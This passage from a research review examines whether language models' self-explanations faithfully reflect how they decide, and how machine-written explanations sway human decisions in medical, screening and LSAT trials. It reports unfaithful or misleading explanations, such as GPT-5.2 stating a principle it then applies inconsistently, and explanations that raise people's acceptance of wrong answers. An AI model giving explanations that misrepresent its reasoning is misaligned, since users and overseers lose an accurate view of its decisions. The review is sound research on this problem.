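The benefit also varied by subject, from an NSG of 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable, and someone who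 read only the first answer could not have known that the model would apply it inconsistently.

These datasets suit the test well because a patient's profile lists only a few features, so an explanation that mentions age or chest pain also applies to the next patient. Each LSAT question contains a different argument. An explanation of the Mill Road question might help predict what the model would do if traffic had doubled, but it has little bearing on a question about headlights. The results therefore may not carry over to LSAT-style reasoning.

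The gains that language models get from explanations may not carry over to human observers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, each a variation on an earlier question. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% after they saw GPT-4's explanation of its earlier answer, an NSG of about 5%. Each figure covers 700 predictions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although this may be partly because they were considering the questions for a second time. Language models that made the same kind of prediction gained far more from the explanations, about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one.

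Participants did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. In other cases a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

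### Explanations from outside the model

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it gives good reasons for the answer, whoever wrote it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for both kinds of explanation, using the three best models in each family.

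| Model family | Explanation by the model itself | Explanation by an outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A model could have such knowledge without inspecting its own workings. If it tends to give weight to a patient's age, it will probably mention age when it explains a decision, and the same tendency will affect its next decision.

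The advantage was small, however. The outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the self-explanations, although their writers had only the question and the answer.

The experts who wrote the LSAT arguments also did not know how RoBERTa had chosen its answers. The NSG results suggest that an outsider's explanation can still reveal a lot about a model if the two judge cases similarly. Modern language models probably do, because they learn from much of the same text. A law-school tutor has much less in common with a 2020 model that may have relied on telltale words. The outside models were also explaining their own answers, whereas the LSAT experts had to defend options they knew were wrong. The experts' arguments would therefore probably have been a worse guide to RoBERTa than the outside explanations were to current models, but no one has measured this.

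### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the usual tests of faithfulness do not work for self-explanations. It applies three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020 and finds that language models break all of them:

- Two models give the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a single language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same question twice, so one run proves little.
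- A model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a change of answer may have nothing to do with the content that the researchers altered.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Many tests therefore delete the words that an explanation refers to and expect the answer to change. But a language model may answer from memory, or go on predicting the sentiment of a review after every positive or negative word has gone.

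The paper also questions whether self-explanations could be faithful in principle, because a model generates them the same way it generates any other text, with no access to a record of how it chose its answer.

These objections are stronger against some tests than others. Researchers can deal with randomness by repeating each question, as in the estimate of the highest possible NSG for Qwen3-32B. Sensitivity to small changes is less of a problem for hint tests, which count only switches to the hinted option, because a stray comma would not reliably move answers to that option. *From Plausible to Actionable* itself concedes that an explanation is probably unfaithful if it refers to the fall in traffic but the model keeps option A after that fact is removed.

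A footnote in the paper sets prediction tests aside on the grounds that they are rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so the paper does not directly answer the finding that self-explanations help predict what models do. That finding also weakens the objection in principle, because an explanation can contain information about how a model decides even if the model cannot look back at its own decision. But the gain in prediction is an average, and any single explanation could be one of the 5% to 15% that mislead every predictor.

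The paper proposes that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate instead of reports on the model. It also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are consistent only if one distinguishes between using a single answer and relying on the model for the next hundred questions. A reader can check the argument for a single answer, but how the model chooses its answers matters when the reader relies on it repeatedly.

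### Causes that nobody planted

Hints are artificial, and a model that handles them well may still give poor explanations elsewhere. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in replies to real users' prompts. An AI agent picked out a strange reply, changed the prompt one detail at a time, and collected 30 new replies to each version.

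In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. The names "max" and "min" had misled the model, much as the word "safe" in option C might mislead a model on the Mill Road question.

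Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether other methods could reveal such causes. They gave a predictor model the original exchange and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. In some conditions, the predictor could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. None of the tools improved its predictions, so they are not yet a dependable substitute for a model's own explanation. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never stated that one caused the other. For one tool, a judge found such a statement for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. The main tests used Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Qwen3-8B, so the tools might do better on other models.

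Training may help models report their real reasons. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of these experiments to answer yes or no when asked whether a given change would alter their behaviour. The models got better at this, including on prompts from a new source and on planted hints that the training had not covered. Earlier methods had often failed to generalise in this way, and one gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Training models to explain the causes of their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results. This is harder because a yes-or-no question names the possible cause, while a user reading a free-text explanation depends on the model to mention it.

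## 2023–2026: what machine-written explanations do to people's decisions

Researchers can test how a generated explanation affects people's decisions whether or not it is faithful. Bansal and colleagues needed experts to write their explanations, but researchers can now use the kind that users see. Most of the newer trials also include people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, but this comparison is imperfect or missing in the two trials with the largest gains.

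### Explanations, sources and contradictions

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, and those who checked its sources often avoided its mistakes. The researchers then studied explanations, sources and contradictions in an experiment with 308 people.

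Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered these questions correctly. A fictional AI called Theta gave the right answer to four of the eight. It gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

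Like the people who wrote the LSAT arguments, ChatGPT was told which answer to defend before it wrote its explanations. Kim and colleagues note that it wrote similar text when they asked it the question without specifying an answer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer.

| What participants saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Rating when right | Rating when wrong |
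|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

When shown only Theta's answers, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The smaller increase could be due to chance, since its standard error is about three points. But when sources were also shown, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points. Without sources, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost the same, so the explanations seem to have done little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

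Sources alone made people agree more with Theta's right answers and less with its wrong ones. With Theta right half the time, people's average accuracy was 44.5% when they saw its answers alone, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both.

This ranking depends on how accurate the AI is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and had drawn the same responses, people would have scored about 63% with bare answers, 72% with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both. Explanations look much better with an accurate AI, even though people still catch fewer of its mistakes.

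Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = .002). The contradictions arose naturally on three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so a contradiction was a reliable warning of a wrong answer, but nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had none.

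### More persuasive writing

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. The 320 participants judged either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Three quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

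People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the bare prediction and the three kinds of explanation (p = .44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction (p = .03). Extremely persuasive text had a weaker effect, perhaps because participants found its exaggerated language unconvincing.

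An unplanned analysis helps explain why accuracy stayed the same. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which probably offset the benefit of accepting more correct ones.

People also took longer to decide when explanations were extremely persuasive, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. The share of participants who were more accurate than the AI was 30.0% with the bare prediction, 31.2% with neutral explanations, and 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles. These differences were not significant, so the trial does not show that persuasive writing makes decisions worse, but it suggests that asking a model for a more convincing explanation is unlikely to improve them.

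### Reasons to reject an innovation proposal

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on people doing real work at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the trial, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals for improving access to health care. The screeners decided which proposals should pass the first round. They worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

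Screeners were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had GPT-4's help. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on a subjective criterion (one that depends on opinion), screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on an objective criterion (one that depends on facts). Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

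Following a recommendation more often improves decisions only if the recommendation is good. The 2026 version of the study therefore compares the screeners' decisions with those of four experts. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Screeners who saw a rationale were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and they rejected more proposals that the expert panel would have let through.

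*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology company Okoone, reports that people agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time both with and without a rationale, compared with 54% for people working alone. If these figures are right, the rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed rather than how many.

The result is weaker than it first appears, because bare recommendations can significantly improve on unaided decisions when recommendations with a rationale do not, even if the two are about equally good. Only a direct comparison between them can show that the rationale did harm, and neither article gives the size of that difference. The panel's verdicts are also opinions, so a screener who disagreed with them on a subjective criterion was not necessarily wrong. The increase in rejections still matters, because later rounds can remove a weak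 proposal but cannot bring back a good one that screeners have turned down.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable medical result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone, and the other three saw one of these outputs from GPT-4:

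- **Standard output:** a single diagnosis with a very brief explanation or none.
- **Differential diagnosis:** five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification.
- **Chain of thought:** a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, which reflects the combined effect of the diagnosis and the reasoning. They were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). This second comparison is the closest the trial comes to comparing the chain of thought with the prediction alone, although the standard output often included a sentence or two of justification.

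Even the smaller gain is not entirely due to the explanations, because the researchers used a different prompt for each format and GPT-4's accuracy changed with the prompt. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations, and the figures for the differential diagnosis refer to the first of its five suggestions.

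| Output | GPT-4's accuracy | Agreement when GPT-4 was right | Agreement when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right with the chain of thought than with the standard output. If radiologists follow a correct diagnosis about 90% of the time, replacing one wrong diagnosis with a correct one could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points (0.05 × 0.9). Better diagnoses could account for more than half of the 7.2-point gain, though less if many radiologists could have solved that case anyway.

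Spitzer and colleagues controlled for differences in GPT-4's correctness between formats in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether its diagnoses and explanations were correct, the chain of thought still had an advantage over the standard output (P = 0.016). They also looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. In these cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the standard output, but the difference was not significant. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which GPT-4's help made the most difference.

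The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the AI's errors. The agreement figures support this when the chain of thought is compared with the differential diagnosis, whose first suggestion radiologists often accepted when it was wrong. They don't support it when the comparison is with the standard output, because radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often with either. Instead, the chain of thought seems to have made them somewhat more willing to accept right diagnoses. That is still useful, and better than the usual pattern in which people accept more right and wrong answers alike. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four or five cases in these two formats, so the trial provides little evidence about how radiologists respond to its errors in general.

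None of the groups achieved complementary performance, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than the radiologists in every group.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions, whereas developers usually train models to give correct answers or to write text that people like. In their main task, people judged whether a person or an AI had written a short online post. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 wrote the AI versions from summaries of the human ones.

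The explanations did not state a verdict. They listed things to look for in the post, such as a certain kind of phrase, and left the decision to the reader. The training had three stages:

1. Three leading language models wrote explanations for 2,712 posts, and 2,452 volunteers used them to make 21,263 decisions. Only 51.3% of these decisions were correct, barely better than guessing.
2. The researchers trained a small network to predict how people would decide after reading a given post and explanation. They call this network a decision simulator.
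3. Another model, Qwen 3.6, wrote eight explanations for each of a new set of posts. The simulator scored them, and training made Qwen more likely to write explanations like those with the best scores.

Let q be the simulator's estimate of the chance that a reader decides correctly. The training aims to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

log q − β·D − γ·(length of the explanation)

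D measures how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour, β sets the penalty for that drift, and γ sets the penalty for writing too much. The logarithm puts the most weight on explanations likely to mislead. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.41 to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.13.

The simulator was far from perfect. Given two explanations of the same post, it identified the one that had led to more correct decisions 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half. This was still enough to produce a clear improvement. Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,277 new participants to seven groups and estimated the following accuracies:

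| What participants saw | Human-written posts | AI-written posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Five other kinds of explanation | 59.9–63.3% | under 50% | 51.2–55.2% |
| Explanations trained on human decisions | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

One of the five other kinds came from a model trained on 18,891 human judgements about which of two explanations was better. People who saw these explanations did little better than those who saw none, even though the model was trained on what people prefer. Another kind came from a model trained on decisions simulated by Qwen rather than real ones. People who saw this kind did best of the five, deciding correctly 55.2% of the time. But Qwen was a poor substitute for people, since it decided correctly 76.4% of the time when given the same explanations from an untrained model that people saw.

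The method also worked on a second task, in which people read a speech from the US Congress and guessed the speaker's party. Their accuracy was 50.7% without explanations, 51.2% with explanations from an untrained model that had seen good and bad examples, and 61.7% with explanations from the trained model.

The 13.6-point gain on the online posts is relative to having no AI help. No group saw the model's prediction on its own, which might have helped just as much. The trained explanations may have worked by hinting at a prediction. An explanation can describe the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too" as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI author, or as informal and emotional, which suggests a human one. GPT-5.4 judged that 81.4% of the trained explanations of AI-written posts pointed towards an AI author, compared with fewer than 40% of the other explanations.

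A reader who treated the trained explanations as hints, and interpreted them as GPT-5.4 did, would have judged 81% of the AI-written posts correctly. Participants judged 60.8% correctly, so telling them the model's prediction might have worked better than giving them a list of things to look for. Nobody tested this, so the results don't show that the explanations add anything to a prediction. They do show that training on human decisions produces better explanations than training on human preferences.

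### Can people check the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Describing how the model reasoned does not achieve this by itself, and many tasks allow no easy check whatever the explanation contains. The effort of checking matters too, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with their mazes. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos describes a reading comprehension experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people accepted the AI's decision without checking.

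The contradictory explanations fit this account well. Anyone who reads that 213 million of South America's 430 million people live in Brazil can see that this is not two thirds, even if they know nothing else about Brazil.

Checking sources seems to explain only part of their benefit. When Theta was wrong, people without links were right 19.5% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none and 37.0% for those who opened one. People opened links in only a quarter of these cases, so checking accounts for about 3 points (0.25 × 12.8) of the eight-point improvement that came with sources. The rest came from people who opened no links, though some of it may be chance. The comparison is rough because participants chose whether to open links, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

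The results on income and student grades also fit this pattern. A participant can confirm in the table that a student studies for five to ten hours a week, but not that such a student will pass. The explanation therefore gives reasons for the prediction but no way to check it, and people followed the AI more without becoming more accurate.

In the innovation trial, the rationale swayed screeners on subjective criteria, where they had nothing to look up. It had no additional effect on objective criteria, which they could compare with the application. Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with a rationale. This is consistent with screeners checking the recommendation, but they might have clicked more because they already had doubts.

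Some of the favourable results are harder to reconcile with the account. Readers of the trained explanations could quickly find the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too", but they could not verify that such phrases are a sign of AI writing, and their decisions still improved. In the radiology trial, a specialist could compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, yet the radiologists followed correct diagnoses about as often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). If they verified the diagnoses, they don't seem to have used the explanations to do so.

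In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations again made people more accurate than the same advice alone, but mainly because people followed the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photos and the other on its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

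An explanation can thus improve accuracy by helping people reject wrong answers or by persuading them to follow an AI that is usually right. Fok and Weld are mainly concerned with complementary performance, and persuading people to follow the AI more cannot take them past the AI's own accuracy. The radiology and used-car results therefore don't refute their account, but they do show that it doesn't hold for every benefit an explanation can have. Someone who distrusts a reliable AI may decide better after reading a convincing explanation, even without checking it, though the same explanation would be harmful if the AI were unreliable.

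People don't always check an AI's answer, even when checking is easy. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 crowd workers to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim. Two documents with the evidence were one click away. Participants named the evidence as their most useful source of information, but they used it less when they also saw a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient, so people may be least likely to check a wrong verdict when its explanation is polished.

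People who skip the check may also learn something false even when the AI's answer is right. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 160 people recognising architectural styles, in which some of them received correct advice with incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations reduced people's accuracy while they had the AI's help and left them worse at the task when they later worked alone. Trials that measure only whether people accept the right answer would miss this harm.

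A computer-checked proof is at the opposite extreme from an uncheckable opinion, because a reader only has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one, however long the proof is.

LSAT questions lie between these extremes. A reader can check an argument for option C of the Mill Road question, but only by doing most of the work of answering the question, whether an expert or a language model wrote the argument. On Fok and Weld's account, then, replacing the expert texts with generated ones, as Cohen and colleagues did in 2026, should do little to help people catch the AI's mistakes unless the generated arguments had more obvious flaws.

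## 2026: language-model and expert explanations compared on LSAT questions

If checking an LSAT argument takes about as much work as answering the question, people's decisions should depend little on whether an expert or a language model wrote the argument. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a study of 80 STEM students, reported in *The Persuasion Paradox*, another version of their paper on visual puzzles.

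Each student answered ten LSAT questions and saw an AI's answer to each one. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group of 20 students saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups of 20 also saw, respectively, an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an expert-written explanation from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, and a probability for each option.

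ChatGPT-5 generated both its explanations and the probabilities in response to one prompt. The prompt described the model as an expert in LSAT questions and included instructions to write one or two sentences on each of the four options, "describing what it says and how it relates to the question or argument", and to state how confident it was in each.

### Where the 17-point lead came from

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, 17 points more than those who saw the expert texts.

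| What students saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert text | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Because the AI was right on 60% of the questions, accuracy is 0.6 times the share of right answers that students accepted plus 0.4 times the error recovery rate:

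ChatGPT-5: 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 53.5 + 19.0 = 72.5

Expert text: 0.6 × 68.3 + 0.4 × 36.2 = 41.0 + 14.5 = 55.5

About 12.5 points of the lead therefore came from accepting correct advice and 4.5 from correcting wrong advice. Even with ChatGPT-5's explanations, students failed to correct 42 of the AI's 80 errors.

Three of the four groups scored below the 60% that a student would have got by copying every AI answer. Students who saw only the AI's answers rejected more than a third of the correct ones. Any text that made students trust the AI more would therefore have raised their scores.

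But greater trust cannot be the whole explanation, because students who saw ChatGPT-5's text corrected more errors than those who saw no explanation (47.5% against 27.5%). If the text had only been more persuasive, they would have corrected fewer. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, showing the argument for the model's top answer helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong.

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students accepted 89.2% of the right answers and at most 52.5% of the wrong ones, since they corrected the other 47.5%. With the expert explanations, students accepted 68.3% of the right answers and at most 63.8% of the wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers are upper limits on overreliance because some students may have rejected a wrong answer but picked another wrong option.

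### How certain the differences are

Cohen and colleagues found that the ChatGPT-5 group was significantly more accurate than each of the other groups (p < .001). A randomly chosen student with ChatGPT-5's explanations would outscore a randomly chosen student from any other group about 85% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

The evidence that ChatGPT-5's explanations outperformed expert ones is stronger for accepting right answers than for correcting wrong ones. Each group gave 120 answers to questions the AI got right and 80 to questions it got wrong. If these answers are treated as independent, the 21-point difference in accepting right answers has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 11-point difference in correcting wrong answers has a standard error of about 8 points and could well be due to chance. The evidence that ChatGPT-5's explanations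 helped students correct errors is stronger when they are compared with the AI's answer alone, where the difference was 20 points and the standard error about 7.5.

The published test doesn't establish whether the four groups differed in error recovery. The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants and compares the groups' ranks, and they report the same result, H(3) = 22.30, for accuracy and error recovery. Two different outcomes would hardly ever give identical values, and the same duplication occurs in their visual-puzzle study, so one of the results is probably a copying mistake. The figure fits accuracy better, since a simple chi-squared test on the numbers of answers gives about 33 for accuracy but only 7 for error recovery (p ≈ .07).

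Recruiting more students would not have removed the uncertainty about errors, because there were only four wrong answers. The minimum standard error, calculated as it was earlier for the 2021 experiment, is 15/√4 = 7.5 points, compared with 5.7 points for that experiment's seven wrong predictions.

The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't rule out that the AI made students worse on the four questions it got wrong, even with ChatGPT-5's explanations. This would be true if the students could have solved more than 47.5% of those questions alone. In 2021, on the questions the model got wrong, people working alone were right 59% of the time and people with the AI were right 44% of the time.

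The expert texts did not produce such low scores in 2021 either. Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis, which combined all the groups with AI help, found that people answered correctly 83% of the time when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, those rates would give 0.6 × 83 + 0.4 × 44 ≈ 67%. That is much closer to the ChatGPT-5 group's 72.5% than to the 55.5% of the students who read expert texts in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the crowd workers of 2021 had passed a screening test, earned bonuses for accuracy, saw confidence scores and answered a different set of questions. Still, some of the 17-point gap may reflect unusually low scores in the expert-text group rather than better explanations from ChatGPT-5.

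### A different writer or a different kind of text

ChatGPT-5 and the experts had different instructions. The experts wrote a supporting argument for each option, including the wrong ones. ChatGPT-5 had to describe each option and how it related to the argument, which is closer to assessing an option than to defending it.

Suppose the AI recommends option C for Mill Road. The expert-style explanation is that the people who use the road every day know its dangers best. ChatGPT-5 might write that option C describes how drivers feel, which casts some doubt on the councillor's claim, and that according to option A, traffic fell by more than accidents did. A student who reads both comments has enough information to see that A is the better answer.

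Participants received ChatGPT-5's text unedited. If this means that they saw all four comments while the expert group saw one argument, the experiment compared two formats as well as two writers. The ChatGPT-5 group would have had more to read, and their text would always have included something about the right answer. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding an argument for a second option, but in their study that option could also be wrong.

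Even if students saw only the comment on the recommended option, the explanations were still written under different instructions. Someone arguing for an option has a reason to hide a weakness that someone describing it could mention. The result may therefore show that balanced comments help more than one-sided arguments, whoever writes them.

Another experiment with four groups could separate these possibilities. Experts would write one-sided arguments for one group and comments on every option for another, and a language model would do the same for the other two. If comments on every option worked better whoever wrote them, the format would be the cause. All the texts would also have to be the same length.

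### How models score on the LSAT now

Language models improved quickly on the LSAT, which has a maximum score of 180. GPT-3.5 scored 149 in early 2023, and GPT-4 scored 163 later that year. On the April 2025 test, GPT-5 missed one of 77 questions and still scored 180. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also missed one question, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed three, and QwQ-32B, a smaller model, missed six. These 2025 models left their successors almost no room to improve on this test.

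Ku found that changing the prompt, shuffling the options or asking several times did not meaningfully affect scores. Turning off the reasoning that models write before they answer lowered the best models' scores by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning. On 1,037 older questions, GPT-5 got 98.8% right with this reasoning and 95.5% without it.

An AI that gets four out of ten LSAT questions wrong is therefore much less accurate than a current model in normal use. On average, GPT-5 would make four mistakes in about 330 questions with reasoning, or in about 90 without it. But the expert texts cover only 20 questions, all from one preparation book. Even without reasoning, a model with GPT-5's average error rate would have only about a 1% chance of making four or more mistakes on 20 questions.

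ChatGPT-5 may have done unusually badly on these questions. Cohen and colleagues used it through the ordinary chat interface, where they could not control its settings, and asked for short comments instead of careful work on a single answer. The groups also may not all have answered the same questions. Cohen and colleagues cite ReClor, Yu and colleagues' collection, as the source of their LSAT questions, whereas Bansal and colleagues had checked that the preparation-book questions were not in their ReClor training data. In the larger visual-puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues selected ten puzzles separately for each group that had AI help. If they did the same with the LSAT, easier questions could explain part of the ChatGPT-5 group's lead.

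The selection also affects what the result means for people who use current models. Suppose the AI is right 98.8% of the time and students accept and correct its answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would score about 89% with ChatGPT-5's explanations, 68% with the expert texts, and 98.8% if they copied the AI. Students would probably trust the AI more if they knew how accurate it was. But with so few errors to catch, almost the only way an explanation can raise accuracy on these questions is by persuading people to accept the answer.

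The probabilities did not help students because ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high one, whether or not that answer was right. It generated these numbers as text, and they may not match its internal probabilities. They hardly tracked the model's errors, which made them a weak baseline and a 25.5-point improvement easier to achieve than it would have been over well-calibrated confidence scores.

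### The opposite result with visual puzzles

The same researchers reached much less favourable conclusions about explanations of visual puzzles. In their staged study with 27 people, the explanation, either a heatmap or a text by Claude 3.7, did not raise accuracy. Average confidence barely changed when the answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues use the term "persuasion paradox" for explanations making people more confident without making them more accurate.

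The increase of 0.2 points is small, and participants had already answered each puzzle twice before they saw the explanation. They may have been reluctant to change their minds again. They adopted the AI's recommendation 35.9% of the time when they were most confident in their first answer and 81.8% of the time when they were least confident.

The larger study, with 100 students, showed each explanation together with the AI's answer. Again the AI was right 60% of the time.

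| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and Claude's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

Students who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5% right. They were slightly more accurate with Claude's explanations, but corrected very few errors. The probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network for solving such puzzles. On the LSAT, they tracked DCNet's accuracy better than ChatGPT-5's stated probabilities tracked ChatGPT-5's accuracy.

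Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have reached 69.5% if DCNet had answered whenever its two leading options were more than ten percentage points apart and students had answered the rest. This calculation used the answers of the students who had seen DCNet's probabilities, not a separate test with new people.

The difference in error correction between Claude's explanations and DCNet's probabilities is hard to interpret because the wrong answers came from different models and were on different puzzles. The puzzles Claude gets wrong may be harder for people than the ones DCNet gets wrong.

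Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast between visual puzzles and the LSAT to the form of the task. A reader of a written explanation of a visual puzzle has to translate sentences back into shapes and positions, which takes up working memory. LSAT questions and their explanations are both text, so the reader can concentrate on checking the explanation.

This plausibly explains why writing might help more with arguments than with shapes, but it cannot explain why ChatGPT-5's texts beat the expert ones, since both were in words. The LSAT and puzzle studies also used different language models to write the explanations, and ChatGPT-5 may have been better at LSAT questions than Claude 3.7 was at the puzzles. To test the effect of form, researchers could give people a written and a drawn explanation of the same rule for the same puzzle.

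### "No automated method" and the expert upper bound

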